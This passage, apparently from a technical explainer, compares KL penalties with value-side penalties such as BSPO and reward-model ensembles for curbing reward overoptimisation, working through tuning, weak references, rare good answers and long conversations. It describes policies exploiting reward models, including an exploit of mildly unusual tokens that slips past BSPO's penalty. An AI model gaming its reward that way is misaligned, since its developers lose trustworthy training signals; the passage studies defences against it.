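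Value penalties seem easier to tune than KL penalties. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable weights on the variance worked, and that four reward models did about as well as five, though three did noticeably worse. BSPO gave similar results with thresholds from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ and with lowest values from −10 to −25, but learned more slowly with a threshold of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁷. The choice of KL coefficient affected results more in these experiments. However, the researchers used a gold model to see where overoptimisation began, and a developer without one would have to pay people to judge responses during training.

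#### A weak reference

A fixed KL penalty keeps the policy near a weak reference, but a temporary one can let it move away. In Poyarkov and colleagues' robot experiments, the reference succeeded in only 46% of scenes that required unfamiliar movements. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 67% after a million steps, and adding a temporary KL penalty raised this to 79%. A policy that started from the reference's weights, without a penalty, reached only 51%, which was worse than ordinary reinforcement learning.

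Value-side penalties depend on the reward model's training data instead of the reference model. That is an advantage only if the data come from a better source than the reference model. If people compared responses from a weak reference model, the reward model was trained on few good answers, and an uncertainty penalty will tend to lower the scores of good answers along with bad ones.

#### Rare good answers

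Suppose a good answer has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 1% under both the reference and the reward data. A policy that always gives this answer has a KL of 50 log 100, or about 230, so the penalty at α = 0.1 is 23. BSPO applies no penalty, because every token is above its threshold. If one token instead has a probability of 0.001%, perhaps because it is an unusual name, the KL penalty rises by only 0.7, while BSPO assigns the token the worst possible value.

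Because of this leniency, an exploit made of 50 mildly unusual tokens also escapes BSPO's penalty, although the reward model's training data probably contained nothing like the whole response. With 64 samples per prompt, PET's training rarely includes an answer that the base model writes once in a million attempts, so it seldom corrects that answer's score, whether the score is too high or too low.

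#### Many turns

The comparisons above all score single responses, so we can only infer what happens over many turns. In the earlier example, a 200-token response had a KL penalty of 1.0 at α = 0.1. A conversation with 20 such responses would have a total penalty of 20, even if the reward for the whole conversation cannot exceed 1. A developer would have to use a smaller α or put the penalty in the loss.

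BSPO would have difficulty with long conversations because unsupported tokens accumulate. If one token in a thousand is unsupported, 18% of 200-token replies contain at least one, and so do 98% of 4,000-token conversations. Messages from users and tools also become part of the state, so the behaviour model has to estimate which tokens are plausible after text it may never have seen. An ensemble trained on single replies would have to extrapolate to whole conversations, where its members may well make the same errors.

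Poyarkov and colleagues showed that a KL penalty can work over a long sequence of decisions, using robot episodes that lasted 80 steps. They did not test a penalty on Q-values, and a robot's actions are a poor proxy for a conversation, in which each reply changes what the other person says next.
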